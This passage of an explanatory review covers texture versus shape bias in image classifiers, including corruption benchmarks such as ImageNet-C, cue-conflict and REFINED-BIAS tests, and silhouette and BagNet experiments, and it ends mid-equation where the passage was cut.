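# Texture bias and robustness in image classifiers: does the fix lie in the data or in the training objective?

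## How classifiers are trained and how their robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Since 2012 the leading classifiers have been neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts using labelled examples. They do very well on clear photographs. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018 the best entry in the field's main contest left the right label out of its top five guesses less than 3% of the time, compared with about 5% for people.

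Neural networks usually lose more accuracy than people do when images are grainy, out of focus, foggy, or drawn rather than photographed. A classifier's robustness is how well its accuracy holds up under such changes. One well-known explanation for the gap is that networks rely on surface texture while people rely on shape. Proposed fixes change either the training images or the objective that training optimises.

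### Convolutional networks

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which are built from filters, small grids of weights. The network lays each filter over every position in the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. One filter may give a high total on a vertical edge, another on a patch of green. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, call this "inherently a local process", since each total depends only on a small neighbourhood of pixels.

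Later layers apply new filters to the totals from earlier ones, often with a pooling step in between. Max pooling, the common kind, shrinks the array by keeping only the largest total in each neighbourhood. A unit's receptive field, the part of the original picture that can affect it, grows with depth. A 3×3 filter on raw pixels has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. If 2×2 pooling and a second 3×3 filter follow, the second filter's receptive field is 8 pixels wide. The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

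Three of these networks recur as reference points: AlexNet, which has eight layers and started the field's boom in 2012; VGG-19, which has nineteen; and ResNet-50, which has fifty. BagNets are modified ResNet-50s whose receptive field is deliberately limited to 9, 17 or 33 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, so they cannot use the arrangement of distant parts. An ordinary ResNet-50 can use that arrangement, but its architecture does not force it to. The main rival design is the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on.

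### Standard training

The usual training set is ImageNet, whose contest version has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A separate validation set holds 50 pictures per category, 50,000 in all, for testing. Training looks for weights that make the following average small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}\,\log p_k(x_i;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, N for the number of training images and K for the number of classes. For image x_i, p_k(x_i; θ) is the probability the network gives to class k, and the label y_ik equals 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The inner sum therefore keeps a single term, and the loss on one image, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01,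 so confident mistakes raise the loss most. The computer takes a batch of images, works out which small change to each weight would lower the batch's average loss, makes the change, and repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole training set dozens of times.

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training images and alters those images only by random cropping and mirroring. Randomly altering training images while keeping their labels is called augmentation, and most fixes that change the data are stronger augmentations.

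The formula contains no term for how the network should reach its answer. Baker and colleagues describe the method as "agnostic about what information to consider". In photographs, a cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together, so a network can lower its loss by using either. High accuracy on ordinary test photographs is therefore not enough to determine which one it used.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

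Researchers define texture and shape differently. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that windows from different parts of the region contain about the same mix of colours, edges and spacings. Fur and brickwork fit this definition, as does a photograph packed with bottles, even though a single bottle has a shape. The paper defines shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, not just its silhouette.

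Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, count repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail as texture. They divide shape into global shape, the outline of the object, and local shape, the form of its parts. To separate the two, they cut the image into a grid and shuffle the tiles. A 3×3 grid destroys the global shape but leaves many parts whole, while a 6×6 grid breaks up the parts too. Baker and colleagues define local shape as a few edge directions close together in a fixed relation, as in the claw of a hammer, and global shape as the relations among larger parts and overall properties such as the ratio of height to width.

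Other definitions rest on arrangement alone. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, define global shape as the configuration of an object's local components. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) use a very strict version of this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generate sixteen square patches that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another, so that only the order separates the two classes. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021) also splits texture by scale, which gives four categories, including "global texture" such as a large patterned background. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) contrasts local with global features instead of shape with texture, because a local feature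 can be either shape or texture.

The curve of a bottle's neck, repeated across a photograph full of bottles, is part of the texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition but appears to be local shape under Burgert and colleagues' definition. Two teams could therefore get identical results from the same network and disagree about whether it relies on texture. Distinguishing texture, local shape and global shape avoids most of this confusion. Texture is a surface pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, local shape is the contours of an object's small parts, and global shape is the object's overall outline and arrangement.

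### Three kinds of test

A corruption is a change to image quality, such as noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, that leaves the object recognisable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a classifier's corruption robustness as an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

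Robustness to corruption is measured by how often the classifier f still returns the true label y after a corruption c, drawn from a set C, is applied to an image x. The images and labels come from D, the distribution that supplied the clean training images. The corruption is chosen independently of the classifier.

An adversarial perturbation is the reverse case, a change that someone computes for the purpose of fooling a particular network. It is usually too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as a minimum:

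$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

The perturbation δ is added to the pixels, and the budget b limits its size. As written, the formula uses one δ for all images, but attacks normally compute a new one for each image, which is harsher. The first quantity is an average over changes chosen independently of the model, while the second is a worst case over tiny changes tailored to it, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other.

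Natural distribution shifts come from how people collected the test images, not from artificial distortion. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical model that learns from one hospital's scans and fails on another hospital's equipment. For ImageNet classes, the test sets include ImageNet-A, which contains unmodified photographs that are hard for networks to classify, and ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain drawings and other renditions. These sets are closer to what a deployed system encounters, but results on them are harder to interpret. When a corrupted image is compared with its clean original, any loss of accuracy must come from the corruption. A sketch of a dog has no matching photograph, and it may differ from the photographs in pose, background and viewpoint as well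 as in style.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built, is the standard corruption test. It applies fifteen corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

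Each of the fifteen test corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Four further corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) are for tuning a method before testing it. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, because doing so makes a model look more robust than it is.

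Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each error with that of a fixed baseline, AlexNet. Let e_f(c, s) be the share of images that a network f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and let A stand for AlexNet. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{e_f(c,1)+e_f(c,2)+\cdots+e_f(c,5)}{e_A(c,1)+e_A(c,2)+\cdots+e_A(c,5)}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE}_f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_f(c)$$

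Mean corruption error (mCE) is usually written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a worse network can score above 100.

Under Gaussian noise, one of the fifteen corruptions, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images, averaged over the severities, and ResNet-50 about 71%, a ratio of 0.80. Under changed brightness, the error rates are 56.5% and about 32%, a ratio of 0.57. If these two corruptions were the whole benchmark, ResNet-50's mCE would be (80 + 57) / 2 = 68.5. Over all fifteen it is 76.7, the baseline for most later methods. ResNet-50 gets roughly 61% of ImageNet-C images wrong, not 76.7%, because the mCE is relative to AlexNet's error. The 61% comes from multiplying each ratio by AlexNet's error for that corruption and averaging the results. On clean images, ResNet-50's error is 23.9%.

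A network can lower its mCE by being more accurate overall, without holding up any better under corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first. Under Gaussian noise, error rises by about 47 points for ResNet-50 (71 minus 23.9) and about 45 for AlexNet (88.6 minus 43.5), so ResNet-50 does slightly worse on this measure. Its relative mCE over all fifteen corruptions is 105. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that between AlexNet and ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". When a new method lowers mCE, it is worth checking whether clean accuracy changed too.

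The choice of corruptions also matters. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that the quality of a robustness estimate varies a lot with the mix of corruptions, and that two corruptions overlap when networks that resist one tend to resist the other. Three of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are pixel noise, so a method that helps only against pixel noise improves results on a fifth of the benchmark. A later companion set, ImageNet-C̄, contains ten corruptions that its makers chose to look as different as possible from the original fifteen.

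### Comparing networks with people

To show that people are more robust than classifiers, researchers need a test that both can take. The usual protocol comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). People do not naturally sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which include over a hundred breeds of dog, so the protocol groups a subset of these classes into sixteen everyday categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, oven, knife, bottle and keyboard). Random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

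In the standard version of a trial, a participant looks at a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, then at the picture for 200, then at a mask of random noise for another 200, and has 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons. The human brain also sends signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones, whereas a standard network makes a single forward pass. The short exposure and the mask make the comparison with networks fairer by limiting how much people can use that feedback, though they cannot rule it out.

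The network gets the same pictures. Its answer is the category whose ImageNet classes have the largest total probability. Under this rule, the answer of a network that spread its probability evenly over all its classes would be "dog", because dogs have the most classes. The procedure for human participants also varies between studies. Burgert and colleagues kept the timing but replaced the icons with written class names in alphabetical order, since an icon is itself a small silhouette and might nudge people towards shape. They also added a button for unclear pictures.

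The groups are small, typically five or six people per experiment in the original study, but each person sees many images, and the twelve experiments total 82,880 trials. Participants have seen rain, snow and bad light throughout their lives. Geirhos and colleagues respond that many of the exact distortions used in the lab were new to all of them, so the human scores at least show that such generalisation is possible.

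### Data fixes and training fixes

Geirhos and colleagues list three suspects for the gap between people and networks: the architecture, the training data, and the training method. Scale, meaning the size of the model and the number of images, makes a fourth. With the architecture and scale fixed, a training run minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

where T is whatever random alteration the images undergo and ℓ is the loss on one image, normally cross-entropy. A data fix changes the images x_i or the alteration T. A training fix changes the objective: it replaces ℓ, adds a term to it, or swaps the average for something else, such as a worst case.

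The boundary between data fixes and objective fixes is not perfectly sharp, because any new augmentation also changes the quantity that training minimises. In practice, a change can count as a data fix if someone could prepare all the altered images in advance, without access to the model, and then train on them with the usual loss and labels. Repainting photographs in the style of random paintings meets this test. Adversarial training does not, because it searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's error, so the images it needs change as the weights are updated.

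Some methods change both the data and the training objective. Wen and colleagues add scrambled versions of the training pictures and give them their own classes, which doubles the number of classes. This adds data, but it also changes the objective, because the network must now tell intact objects from scrambled ones. Modern training recipes more often make the effects of data and objective hard to separate. Burgert and colleagues compare a ResNet-50 trained with a basic recipe to one trained with a recent recipe that combines stronger augmentation, more regularisation (penalties and random interference that discourage overfitting) and a longer schedule. The architecture is the same, so any difference between the two must come from the recipe, but the comparison doesn't show which ingredient caused it.

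Comparing the two fixes means keeping the architecture and scale fixed, then measuring how much of the accuracy lost to distortions returns when only the images change and how much returns when only the objective changes. The test distortions must have played no part in training, which matters all the more if, as some argue, nobody can list every corruption in advance.

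## Tests in which shape and texture point to different answers

Shape and texture nearly always point to the same label in ordinary photographs, so researchers make pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat covered in elephant skin, and see which label the classifier gives. Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in 2018. Researchers still use their pictures, called cue-conflict images, and much of the dispute over texture is about whether these images are a fair test.

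The team also tested images with all texture removed. Networks did far worse than people on black silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on line drawings extracted from the same photographs. But a network trained only on photographs might fail on a line drawing because the picture is unfamiliar, whether or not the network depends on texture. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

### Building the images

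The team started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the sixteen everyday categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. For animals, the texture was usually a close-up of skin or fur. Manufactured objects rarely have a distinctive surface, so for these the team used pictures crowded with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. The team replaced any source photograph that one or more of the four networks in the study misclassified. Otherwise, a network might fail to answer "elephant" only because it could not recognise that particular photograph of elephant skin.

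The team then combined the photographs by style transfer. This procedure feeds an object photograph and a texture photograph through a network already trained on ImageNet, then adjusts the pixels of a new picture, step by step, towards two targets. In the deeper layers, the new picture should produce the same responses as the object photograph, which preserves the object's contours and layout. It should also have the same Gram matrices as the texture photograph. If F_ip is the response of filter i at position p in some layer, the Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

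$$G_{ij}=\sum_{p}F_{ip}\,F_{jp}$$

The sum runs over all positions, so G measures how strongly filters i and j respond together but not where. Matching G spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background.

The source photographs allow 7,680 combinations, too many for one person to view in a session, so the team made five images for each of the 256 pairs of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same category, because they contain no conflict, and uses the other 1,200.

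### What people and networks answered

Ten people each classified the full set of images in 47 minutes, with the brief exposures and the screen of sixteen icons described earlier. Their instructions were to click on the category they saw, and included the statement that "there is no right or wrong answer". AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet (another convolutional network of the period) and ResNet-50 classified the same images.

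An answer can name the shape category, the texture category or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that name one of the two:

$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

Texture bias is one minus this figure. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while all four networks fell below half.

| | Shape bias | Texture bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
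| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50's top three labels for the cat with elephant skin were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%). Networks that were much deeper, wider or more compact also favoured texture, as did a network trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection.

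The exact percentages depend on the training run. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that Geirhos and colleagues later tested versions of the networks from another software library, trained with random cropping. ResNet-50 stayed at 22.1%, but VGG-16 dropped to 9.2%. AlexNet dropped to 25.3%, so its earlier result near 50% was not a stable property of its design.

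Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. One group, told to ignore texture and click on the shape, answered almost exactly as the neutral group had. The other was told to ignore shape and click on the texture, but still gave mostly shape answers, and the median response time rose from 828 to 942 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people use shape by default and find it extremely difficult to ignore.

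### What the ratio leaves out

The formula drops every answer that names neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show what this can hide. Suppose one network names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%, and another names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%:

$$\frac{8}{8+2}=\frac{80}{80+20}=0.8$$

Out of 1,200 images, the weaker network's answer matches the shape in 96, the texture in 24, and neither in 1,080. The stronger network's answer matches the shape in 960 and the texture in the other 240. Both have a shape bias of 80%. A network's shape bias can also rise without any improvement in its recognition of shape, if its recognition of texture gets worse.

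Papers also average shape bias in different ways, which adds some noise to comparisons. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* pools or averages over many images per category, whereas *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the categories' shape biases.

Like the shape-bias ratio, the separate counts of shape and texture answers support the original finding. Hermann and colleagues' ResNet-50 named the texture on 48.4% of the images and the shape on 11.7%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5%. It gave texture answers about four times as often as shape answers, though it named neither on the remaining 40% of images.

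Kim and colleagues also object that the test ignores the probability a network gives to ImageNet classes outside the sixteen permitted categories. If a network's three highest-scoring labels are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order, and rabbits are not on the list, the test records "cat" and may count it as a correct shape or texture answer, even though the network ranked it second. Their own data show that this restriction did not create the texture bias. When all 1,000 labels count, ResNet-50's texture share rises from 0.78 to about 0.81, and AlexNet's from 0.74 to 0.80. However, the networks appear to recognise the images less well with the full list. On average, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks in the study identified the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%.

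### Texture in the background

In a cue-conflict image, the texture fills the frame, while the object's contours take up only a small part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this biases the result toward texture, because convolutional networks add up local evidence from across the image.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested this by editing the original images without changing the scoring or the trained ResNet-50. Shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3% when they painted the area around each object white, and to 87.7% when they also halved the object's width and height. Halving both dimensions leaves a quarter of the textured area but half the length of outline, so there is twice as much outline per unit of texture. The network named either the shape or the texture class on about 66% of images both with and without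 the white background, but on 57% with the smaller objects.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded out the background in six steps and adapted their scoring from experiments with children. Each trial has a reference image, a second image that shares only its shape and a third that shares only its texture. Shape bias is the share of trials in which the network's internal responses to the reference are closer to its responses to the shape match than to the texture match, so chance is 50%. Shape bias rose in every network as the background faded. The standard ResNet-50 went from 2% to slightly over 50%, while several vision transformers reached 70 to 80%.

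This scoring also has a weakness, because even untrained ResNet-50s strongly favoured shape. Two images of the same cat in the same position are similar simply because they share many pixels. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and the scores stayed above half. When they repeated the original labelling procedure on the faded images, the supervised networks showed a very similar pattern.

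A white background does not always reverse the result. Geirhos and colleagues also cut object silhouettes out of texture photographs and placed them on white, and networks still favoured texture, though less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object. A cut-out keeps only the outermost edge, whereas style transfer also keeps features such as eyes, wheels and handles. If they are right, ResNet-50 favoured the shape label in their edited images partly because of the shapes of small parts, so the 66.3% figure does not measure a preference for the overall outline.

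People saw the unedited images, in which texture also filled the background, and still chose shape. The textured background can explain a network's low score, but not why the same background affected people so little. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. White backgrounds are also unusually helpful to networks in choosing shape. When Wolff and Wolff put the textured objects in front of landscapes, ResNet-50's shape bias was 55.2%, close to an even split.

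*3DB* (2021) describes a tool for testing classifiers on rendered scenes and provides evidence that does not depend on style transfer. Its developers rendered eight three-dimensional models in each of seven animal skins, which gave 56 objects with the texture confined to the object. Among pictures that the network had classified correctly with the normal surface, the new skins cut accuracy by 90 to 95%. The surface evidently matters a great deal on realistic objects too. However, the fall in accuracy does not show that the network chose the class matching the texture, since it could also have failed because it had never seen anything like a zebra-striped mug.

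### Small shapes inside the texture

Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture half of these images also contains colour and local shape. In one of their examples, an airplane is filled in with clocks. A network that answers "clock" may have recognised the round faces of the small clocks, which is recognition by shape on a small scale. Such cases are not rare, because eleven of the sixteen categories are manufactured objects, for which the texture photographs typically show many copies of the object.

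Kim and colleagues tested whether style transfer cleanly separates shape from texture in cue-conflict images. They ranked the categories by how often networks got them right on these images and on purer shape pictures. The rankings for shape accuracy on the cue-conflict images correlated with those for edge drawings but hardly with those for silhouettes. The rankings for texture accuracy also correlated somewhat with those for the shape pictures, which they should not if the separation were clean.

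Geirhos and colleagues count crowds of objects as texture. Under that definition, the result still supports the claim that classifiers favor a repeated local pattern over the arrangement of the whole object. It does not establish a preference for surfaces such as fur and brickwork in particular, because the test cannot distinguish that from a preference for small shapes.

### Whether people can read the images

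Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Excluding answers that name neither cue does not fully solve this problem. If style transfer has destroyed an object's contours but kept the texture, a network can only identify the texture correctly, and the image counts towards texture bias.

Damaged shapes are probably not the main cause of the networks' low scores, though. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images, and the participants got the shape right 78% of the time. When Wolff and Wolff removed images in which the frame cuts off part of the object, such as the tip of a knife, ResNet-50's shape bias rose only from 21.4% to 23.2%.

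The textures are a bigger problem, mainly for the human results. Kim and colleagues' participants named the texture correctly only 42% of the time. In the original data, Hermann and colleagues found that people told to answer by texture were right 14.2% of the time, where guessing gives 6.25%. Geirhos and colleagues took that group's shape answers as a sign that people cannot ignore shape. But the participants may have chosen the shape because it was the only thing they could recognise.

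People had recognised almost all the texture photographs before style transfer, so something in the combined images made the textures hard to see. Style transfer itself may be the cause. As Hermann and colleagues observe, it uses the features of an ImageNet-trained network, so the images are not independent of the kind of model being tested. The procedure may keep the statistics a network uses to recognise elephant skin but lose some of what a person needs.

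The cut-out silhouettes provide a partial check because making them involves no style transfer. The 32 people who saw them still favoured shape. Geirhos and colleagues found these results much harder to interpret, since a patch of texture inside a silhouette does not cleanly separate the two cues. People and networks differ in the same direction under both methods, but the size of the difference, 95.9% against 22.1%, comes from one set of images.

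The icons on the answer screen may have raised the share of shape answers people gave, as both Burgert and colleagues and Tartaglini and colleagues suspect. The version with written names used different pictures, so the size of this effect on the conflict images has not been measured. It would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between people and networks, and it cannot have affected the networks' results.

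### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues' replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, uses images that each carry a single cue, so shape and texture never conflict. The shape images come from ten categories with distinctive forms, such as clock and hourglass, and the texture images come from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each category has 300 source photographs, for a total of 6,000.

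To make a shape image, the team isolates the object, blurs its interior to suppress the surface pattern, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the edge, and rearranges them. People then check the images by eye, although the main findings held without this step.

The score uses the network's ranking of all its labels. If r_i is the rank of the correct label for image i among N images carrying one cue, the sensitivity to that cue is

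$$\text{Sens}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label adds 1 if it is ranked first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. Like the earlier ratio, it doesn't show how large either sensitivity is, but the two sensitivities appear alongside it.

People identify the shapes and textures in these images much better than in the older cue-conflict images. The 66 people who took the new test got 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures right. Kim and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between people that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. It was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 on the older images.

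The standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the older one. (The sensitivities in the paper's appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) The new figure means that the network ranks the right label about as well for contour drawings of clocks and hourglasses as for patches of strawberry and coral. It does not measure which label the network would choose for a clock covered in strawberry skin, so it is not a correction of the old figure. It also depends on the choice of categories, and an easier set of textures would raise it.

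Comparisons between networks on the same images are more informative. BagNet-9, which can only use features up to nine pixels wide, has a sensitivity of 0.05 to shape and 0.72 to texture, so recognizing the shape images does seem to require more than tiny local features. AlexNet, the most shape-biased of the four original networks, is now more biased towards texture (0.61) than VGG-16 (0.55).

Kim and colleagues also compared a baseline ResNet-50 with 31 others that each add some training method. They predicted which methods should shift a network towards shape and checked whether each test showed that shift. In the table, "no clear change" means the difference from the baseline was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

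| Added training method | Models | Prediction | Cue-conflict images | REFINED-BIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending or masking training images | 8 | shape | towards texture | towards shape |
| Distorting texture | 5 | shape | towards shape | towards shape |
| Stylised or conflicting training images | 3 | shape | no clear change | towards shape |
| Matching altered copies of an image, without labels | 3 | shape | no clear change | towards shape |
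| Adversarial training | 12 | neither | towards shape | no clear change |

REFINED-BIAS matches all five predictions, while the older test matches only one. This is limited evidence for REFINED-BIAS, because the predictions are the team's own and could be wrong. The eight networks in the top row also differ in their loss function, optimiser and length of training, so blending and masking may not have caused the changes. When Kim and colleagues used categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, the four predicted shifts towards shape were no longer significant, and adversarial training produced a significant change that they had not predicted.

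Because shape bias is a ratio, it can rise even when a network gets no better at recognising objects from their contours. For example, one of the networks adversarially trained against the largest perturbations has a shape bias of 74% on the cue-conflict images, compared with 22% for the baseline. On REFINED-BIAS, however, its sensitivities to shape (0.43) and texture (0.50) are both lower than the baseline's.

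### What survives of the original claim

On the original images, standard convolutional networks mostly give the texture label and people mostly give the shape label. Several teams have reproduced the network result with their own code, and it does not depend on the short list of answers or on the incomplete objects.

The claim that these networks have a general texture bias is harder to defend. The same ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 21% or 88% depending on the background and the size of the object, so the score depends on the test images as well as the network. A network with a low score can still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal responses of frozen networks to cue-conflict images. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, these classifiers identified the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%. From the last block of ResNet-50, they identified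 the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9%. Shape was harder to recover from the layers after that, which suggests that the networks lose much of the shape information before they produce an answer.

The original paper went further and concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". A conflict test cannot establish this, because it measures which cue a network prefers, whereas reliance is how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing. Imagine a network that gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, then picks the class with the most points. It chooses texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is zero. Yet if the texture is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the 2 points for shape still put "cat" first, so accuracy does not fall. Burgert and colleagues base their experiments on this distinction, suppressing one cue at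 a time. Some recent studies that use the older test also make the distinction. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) presents a training method that moves networks towards shape answers, and describes the change as a shift in preference, not a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

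## Tests that remove or isolate one kind of cue

A more direct way to measure a classifier's reliance on a cue is to remove that cue from the image and see how far accuracy falls. The oldest version of this test uses silhouettes and line drawings, which keep an object's contours but remove its surface detail.

### Silhouettes and outlines

Networks did much worse than people on Geirhos and colleagues' silhouettes and edge drawings. Missing colour was probably not the cause, because both networks and people did well on greyscale versions of the same photographs.

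Baker and colleagues ran similar tests on VGG-19 and AlexNet in 2018, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000. VGG-19 recognised 20 of 40 black silhouettes on white, and AlexNet recognised 15. Of 40 outline drawings, which people named easily, VGG-19 recognised two and AlexNet recognised one.

Missing texture cannot be the whole reason. When the team recoloured the silhouettes white on black, the count fell from 20 to 7, and with red on white it was 9. The contours were identical and none of the versions had any texture, so the drop must come from the colours. Photographs of backlit objects look much like black silhouettes, but the training set probably contains few objects that look like white ones. VGG-19 also wrongly gave "envelope" as its first or second choice for 14 of the 40 outline drawings, presumably because an envelope is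 also a white area with thin dark lines. An unfamiliar look therefore probably causes some of the failures, and the test cannot separate its effect from that of the lost texture.

Successes are easier to interpret, since a silhouette contains nothing but its contour, and VGG-19 must have used that to recognise those 20. To find out which contours mattered, Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that the network recognised, cut them up and rearranged the parts. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students who saw each picture for one second named 97% of intact silhouettes but only 23% of the rearranged ones. When the team gave the six silhouettes a sawtooth edge, the network failed but people had no difficulty. The team concluded that these networks use local shape but have no access to global shape. That conclusion rests on only six pictures, and the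 arrangement did have some effect, since VGG-19 gave the right label 2.26 times as much probability, on average, when the parts were in place.

### BagNets

If local features are enough for a few silhouettes, they might be enough for ImageNet as a whole. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested this with BagNets, the networks introduced earlier that see only small patches. They limited the receptive field by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen it. A BagNet scores every patch separately for every class and averages the scores:

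$$s_k(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} w_k\cdot g(x_p)$$

Here g(x_p) is a list of 2,048 numbers that describes patch p, w_k holds the weights for class k, and P is the number of patches. Each term in the sum depends on only one patch, so the score doesn't depend on the order of the patches.

The table combines top-five accuracies from Geirhos and colleagues, who also supply ResNet-50's top-one accuracy, with top-one accuracies for BagNets from Doshi and colleagues.

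| Network | Width of patch (pixels) | Right label in top five | Right label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 80.3% | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | whole picture | 92.9% | 76.1% |

Most ImageNet photographs can be classified correctly by a method that ignores how the parts fit together, so standard training on ImageNet puts only weak pressure on a network to learn global shape. There is some pressure, because BagNet-33's top-1 accuracy is still 15 percentage points below ResNet-50's.

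The patches that BagNets use can contain small shapes, such as a beak or a finger, so BagNets do not show that texture in the narrow sense is enough to classify images. Brendel and Bethge looked up which patches gave the most evidence for each class. These patches showed beaks for flamingos and text for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

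Brendel and Bethge also looked for signs that ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis method that keeps the Gram matrices but loses the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise. The method does not work for ResNets, and it was unclear why.

A second test could include ResNets. In a BagNet, covering several well-separated parts of a picture must lower a class score by exactly the sum of what covering each part alone would do:

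$$\ell(x)-\ell\Big(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Big)=\sum_i\Big[\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\Big]$$

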